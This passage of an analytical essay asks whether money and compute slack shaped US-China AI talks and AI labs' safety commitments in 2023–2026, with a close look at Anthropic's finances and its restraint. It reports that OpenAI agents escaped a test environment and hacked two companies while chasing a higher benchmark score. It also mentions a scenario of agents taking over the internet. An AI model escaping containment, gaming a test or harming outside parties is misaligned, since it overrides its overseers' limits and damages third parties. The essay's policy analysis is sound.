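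Growth is also a poor measure of what a government has to spare. The American government borrowed around 6% of GDP in both 2024 and 2025 despite healthy growth, so it had little slack in its budget. But the budget may not matter, because companies pay most of the cost of AI rules. The rules hurt the government later, if they reduce jobs, tax receipts or the country's lead over its rivals.

American states would provide a better test, since there are 50 of them and many are passing AI laws under the same federal government. A rise in the oil price brings unexpected revenue to Alaska and North Dakota but not to Vermont. Researchers could check whether states that receive such windfalls then pass stricter AI laws than other states. Even that would test only whether windfalls lead a state to regulate its own market, not whether they help rivals agree on limits.

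### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

The United States and China began to cooperate on AI safety in the autumn of 2026, though their written commitments are modest. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, both governments published lists of what they had agreed. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. The two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

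*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American version, which is almost the same but refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use this term. China's list still uses "AI".

Leaders and officials have claimed rather more than the two governments have written down together.

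| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI, with the next exchange in or by November | Both governments' written lists, September |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments' written lists, September |
| Sharing methods for testing advanced models before release | A speech by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, 10 November |
| AI should always remain under human control | Xi's remarks in China's account of the Shenzhen summit, 19 November |
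| Humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI | Bessent on American television, 20 November |

Bessent described the military agreement in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an account of the Shenzhen meeting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, does not mention a military agreement. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work towards human control. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of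 military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

Even the incident channel lacks important details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If a company's model escaped from a test environment, for example, neither country would be clearly obliged to report it.

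Trump has resisted stronger AI regulation. In September he said he would leave it "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main safeguard (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he didn't want new guardrails because he hoped to preserve America's lead. At Shenzhen, he again warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

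The talks provide little evidence about slack, because the two countries agreed to a dialogue and a telephone line, which cost almost nothing. Neither measure delays a model or takes a chip out of use, so a government could accept them in a boom or a recession. They also don't save governments money the way the 1922 naval treaty did. Concern about incidents more naturally explains a channel for reporting them, and the announcement followed weeks of public calls for stricter AI rules.

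Economic interests may still have helped indirectly. The September deal included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods from each side, and both governments wanted their trade truce to last. Leaders who are already meeting to protect trade can easily add AI to the agenda. If either economy became less dependent on the other, or a recession increased pressure for tariffs, the AI talks might lose that support even if nobody's view of AI changed.

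The United States also kept defending its lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that keeping American labs ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this and the military agreement, and he may be right, because a rule about human involvement does not change which country is ahead. A shared limit on the size of training runs would be much harder to agree on. China might see it as a way to make America's lead permanent, while American officials might worry that China would use the time to catch up.

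Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Putting the military agreement in writing would be a real advance, but it would not show whether either country is willing to make sacrifices for safety. To show that, they would have to agree to a demanding measure, such as delaying the release of their most capable models until both had finished testing them.

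## AI companies' safety commitments under money and compute pressure, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have made more safety promises than the US and Chinese governments have. Since October 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts to sell shares to the public, outsiders have been able to compare one company's promises with its spending. American AI developers became much richer between 2023 and 2026, but the two best-known promises that individual companies had made failed or weakened, while the companies became more supportive of limits that would bind everyone. If slack alone made them careful, their individual promises should have become stronger.

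| Date | Commitment or statement | Money at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI promises a safety team 20% of its computing power | Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in January |
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safety measures fall behind | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Anthropic raises $30 billion |
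| July 2026 | Over 1,200 AI workers ask for tools to slow AI down | OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive calls for pacing; six companies sign the White House Accord | Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's leaders propose limits on AI's abilities | Anthropic's share sale raises $81.3 billion |

### Two promises from 2023

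In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The promise did not cover chips that OpenAI acquired later, so the team's share would shrink as the company's supply grew. If that supply doubled every year, the 20% would fall to 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four.

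OpenAI doesn't seem to have delivered even that. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting 20%. Fortune relied on anonymous sources, but their accounts were consistent with Leike's.

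OpenAI had plenty of money in 2023 but not enough chips, because demand for ChatGPT had grown faster than anyone could build data centres. The safety team lost out to the product teams in the competition for chips, as Cyert and March's theory of slack would predict.

Anthropic made a stricter promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month, so it was not short of money.

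According to TIME, the new policy still promised a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition depends on Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, so another $30 billion would not make it easier to meet. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a related rule that also depends on what rivals are doing. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' systems already create much of the risk, both its board and an independent trust must approve.

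### From the Hugging Face breach to the White House Accord

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for a stock market listing to the American financial regulator. Three days later it became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

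On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training new models.

A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signers wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone.

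The warnings became sharper in early September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the head of Anthropic's alignment science team publicly agreed with Coxon but said he thought Anthropic was trying its best.

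Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then set out a plan with three steps:

- each leading company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access that employees have;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. The second and third steps depend on other companies and governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, also agreed that development needed to slow. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already rejected a pause, arguing that China wouldn't join.

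The White House Accord followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee at each company review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

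The accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, which is why it fails to slow the race in Gan's model. At the same event Trump backed rapid data centre expansion, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Less than a month earlier, Amodei had asked for limits on speed. After the signing he said only that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

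According to The Next Web, Altman and Brockman returned to the subject on 30 November, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied within days that Anthropic was willing to work on the idea but that companies could easily game this measure. The two companies were at least arguing about where to set a limit and how to measure it, neither of which the accord addresses.

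### What Anthropic had to spare

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and new models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus, estimates third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion.

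Profit is a poor measure of Anthropic's slack. The company reported a loss of about $80 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing notes that investors could exchange for shares, after the shares rose in value. Anthropic's cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion, and it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

Anthropic's commitments are even larger. Kahn puts them at $475 billion or more for cloud computing, and up to $750 billion with leased chips. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amended filing in November put the total at $900.9 billion, up from $895.4 billion in an earlier version. Because Anthropic will pay this over almost two decades, its slack depends on how far ahead you look.

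| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash on hand | 131 |
| A year's revenue at the third-quarter rate | 67 |
| Payments due in the year from October 2026 | 71 |
| Average yearly payments from then until the end of 2030 | 117 |

Anthropic has a lot of slack in the first year. Its revenue would nearly cover the payments even if sales stopped growing, and it would still have most of the $131 billion after paying its staff. After that, if sales stayed at the third-quarter rate, it would fall $50 billion short every year before wages, and its cash would last about two and a half years at most. Anthropic therefore resembles Lab A in the earlier example until late 2027, and Lab B afterwards unless it keeps growing.

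Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Its customers have made much smaller commitments to it. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. Most customers can cut their use or leave at short notice.

Three things make Anthropic's position safer than it looks from these figures. Revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, so a year without growth would be a sharp change. Amodei has said that the company plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the worst tenth of the outcomes it considers possible. Anthropic can also leave at least one large contract early. It agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but according to the news site Your AI Reference (2026), either side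 can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic then raised more cash in November, when it and some of its existing shareholders sold shares worth a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold at $83 and ended their first day at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

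Sharma suggests that a board test its safety promises by asking what a 90-day delay would do to the company's finances. Anthropic would pass easily. Although it would owe its suppliers about $17 billion over those 90 days whether or not it released anything, it could cover a loss of half its quarterly revenue, or $8.4 billion, fifteen times over.

But customers might not come back. If a fifth of them moved permanently to a rival that had kept releasing models, Anthropic would lose about $13 billion a year, or $57 billion by the end of 2030. It would avoid most of that loss if the delay also bound its rivals. Anthropic therefore has enough slack to pay for a pause, but may not have enough to cover losing its place in the market.

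As in the mines, the boom has made it easier for Anthropic to pay for caution, but it has also increased how much the company's owners could lose from it. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports the company's value on its first day of trading. If announcing a delay reduced that value by 5%, shareholders would lose $75 billion. The same percentage fall would have cost them about $9 billion in late 2025, when Anthropic was worth $183 billion.

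Outside shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic to hurry, though. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the independent trust can generally choose a majority of the board. The company also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public's. Its managers therefore have the freedom from shareholder pressure that Jensen warned about in his work on free cash flow.

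### Restraint that cost something

Calling for a slowdown costs nothing. The companies have also taken some steps that did cost something.

| Step | Who decided | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back Anthropic's Mythos model from general release, April 2026 | Anthropic | Sales of the model |
| Delaying the training of a new Anthropic model | Anthropic | More than a month |
| Pausing development after the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | Some training time |
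| Withdrawing Anthropic's two most advanced models, June 2026 | US government | About three weeks of sales |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Desks, laptops and some secrecy |
| Postponing a share sale | OpenAI | Cash it could have raised in 2026 |

In the clearest case of a company choosing to lose time, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training on a new model by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue growth.

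Growth of 45% a quarter is about 13% a month, so if the delay had pushed all of Anthropic's growth back by one month, its third-quarter revenue would have been roughly $2 billion lower. The actual loss was probably smaller, because sales depend on much more than the date of one training run. Anthropic also had a selfish reason for the delay, since the model was one of its most valuable assets and a thief could have copied it.

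Anthropic probably gave up more sales by holding back Mythos. According to Axios, the company had still not released the model in April, when it revealed that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. But serving millions of customers would have taken a lot of computing power, so holding the model back cost Anthropic less than the sales it lost.

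OpenAI's pause is harder to assess. Altman described it as a pause in model training, while Axios later wrote that the company had paused parts of its development. OpenAI also shut down one of the models involved in the breach and cut off its researchers' access to it. Losing access may have slowed the researchers' work, but the shutdown lost OpenAI no sales because it had never planned to release the model. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September, so the pause did not keep it from competing for long.

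Admitting evaluators costs little money, but it lets outsiders see a company's plans and mistakes. It also makes a later agreement easier to check, which is why Fudenberg and Koh suggest it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit evaluators before agreeing on any verifiable limit.

The record is weakest on how much computing power companies give to safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, without giving a number. Setting aside 20% of its research computing for safety, the share OpenAI once promised, would have cost Anthropic about $1.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could have afforded that, but the published spending figure doesn't separate safety research from the rest. A company could therefore cut its safety team's chips when resources ran short, as OpenAI reportedly did, and outsiders would learn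 of it only if somebody resigned.

OpenAI postponed its share sale beyond 2026, citing its continuing safety work, according to ABC News. Selling shares would have brought in cash, but OpenAI would also have had to explain every delay to new investors. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for waiting. It had raised $122 billion in March, so it could wait more easily than a company running out of money.

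### Why the companies called for a slowdown

Growing wealth may have helped Anthropic and OpenAI afford restraint, but it was probably not the main reason their leaders called for pacing. Both companies had more money than ever when their leaders made those calls, and a company with enough cash to cover a year's expenses can survive a slower year. But Anthropic was also rich in January, when Amodei thought a slowdown was unrealistic, and in February, when it dropped its promise to pause alone. If growing wealth had been the main cause, Anthropic should have gradually become more willing to bear costs by itself. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit evaluators but still will not otherwise pace its development alone.

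Amodei gives two other reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face breach. He thinks a more capable group of agents, behaving equally badly, might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

The timing fits this explanation much better. OpenAI paused its training after the breach, and the staff statement came a week after the company disclosed the breach. But the breach can't explain Anthropic's call for a way to pause, which came seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic warned then that AI might soon build its own successors, which fits Amodei's first reason.

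Amodei also argues that extra time has become more useful. In 2023, he says, models were too weak to show the kinds of deception researchers needed to study, so a pause would have achieved little. This would make companies more willing to slow down even if they were no richer, because the same delay would now improve safety more. Amodei has an interest in this argument because he kept building models throughout those years, but it may still be right.

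Critics suspect that slowing down also suited the companies' business. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's accounts give this suspicion some support. In the first half of 2026, about 80% of its computing spending went to research and new models, and all of its sales came from the 20% spent on serving customers. If every company slowed its research together, Anthropic could use some of its research chips to serve more customers without falling behind its rivals. It would gain less if customers didn't want the extra capacity, or if rivals also added capacity and prices fell.

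Anthropic also had a competitive reason to want a slowdown in September. Mowshowitz thinks the company had struggled against OpenAI during the third quarter, partly because customers disliked several of its models. A slowdown could have given it time to catch up. But Altman supported pacing too, even though OpenAI had just released a model that many people considered a great advance. OpenAI might have wanted to preserve its lead, but the same slowdown was unlikely to do that and also help Anthropic catch up. Competitive self-interest therefore explains either company's position better than it explains why they agreed.

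Warnings about AI can also help to sell it. The State of AI, a website, argues that talking about existential risk has had little downside for Anthropic and has helped it stand out from competitors. Anthropic repeated the warning in its prospectus, where such talk is riskier because a company can face legal action over what it tells investors. It said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But companies have a legal reason to list every possible danger, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the existential risk.

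Safety rules might also protect large companies from competition by small ones. If an outside audit cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that 26 state attorneys general have urged Congress to pass AI safety laws without shielding the leading companies from competition.

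The companies' behaviour fits this theory only partly. The accord binds only its signers, so it doesn't yet burden start-ups, although a law based on it might. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, says OpenAI has also tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that wanted to use rules against smaller rivals would have welcomed those proposals. OpenAI's opposition looks more like an attempt to preserve its own freedom to act, and it's hard to reconcile with Altman's enthusiasm for outside evaluators.

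The three explanations may apply to different parts of what happened. Faster progress and the breach best explain why the calls came in the summer and autumn of 2026. The companies' business interests help to explain why they asked for limits on everyone and then signed an accord that did not restrict how fast any of them could go. Money probably mattered less as a motive than as something that made a pause possible, since OpenAI could hardly have stopped training in July if it had needed a new model to pay that month's bills.

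### Richer and poorer developers

Anthropic was the first to promise outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI followed. Both have relied on investors for most of their money. Google and Meta each take in well over $100 billion a year from advertising and could keep paying their AI researchers through a long delay, so they should have led the way if wealth made developers careful. Google and Meta were not hostile to pacing. Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, according to Chen.

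Other differences between the companies could easily hide an effect of money. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and they have attracted staff who care about it, such as Coxon. OpenAI caused the incident that led to widespread alarm, so it had more reason to show that it took safety seriously. With only four or five companies to compare, nobody can separate these influences from the effect of how much cash a company has.

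The companies are also financially linked, since Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop AI models and sell computing power to Anthropic. SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year if Anthropic ended their contract because of a slowdown. Other suppliers face less risk at first, because Anthropic must pay for much of the computing power whether it uses it or not. These obligations make a pause less threatening to those suppliers, but they also mean that a pause would save very little money, unlike the naval treaty of 1922.

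None of these companies was short of cash in 2026, so their record can't show how a developer short of cash would treat its safety commitments. The nearest example is OpenAI's safety team, which was short of chips while the company was growing quickly. Anthropic may provide a better example after late 2027, when its yearly payments rise well above its current revenue. If its sales have stopped growing by then, it will have to decide whether to keep the evaluators and the month-long delays while it looks for money to make those payments.
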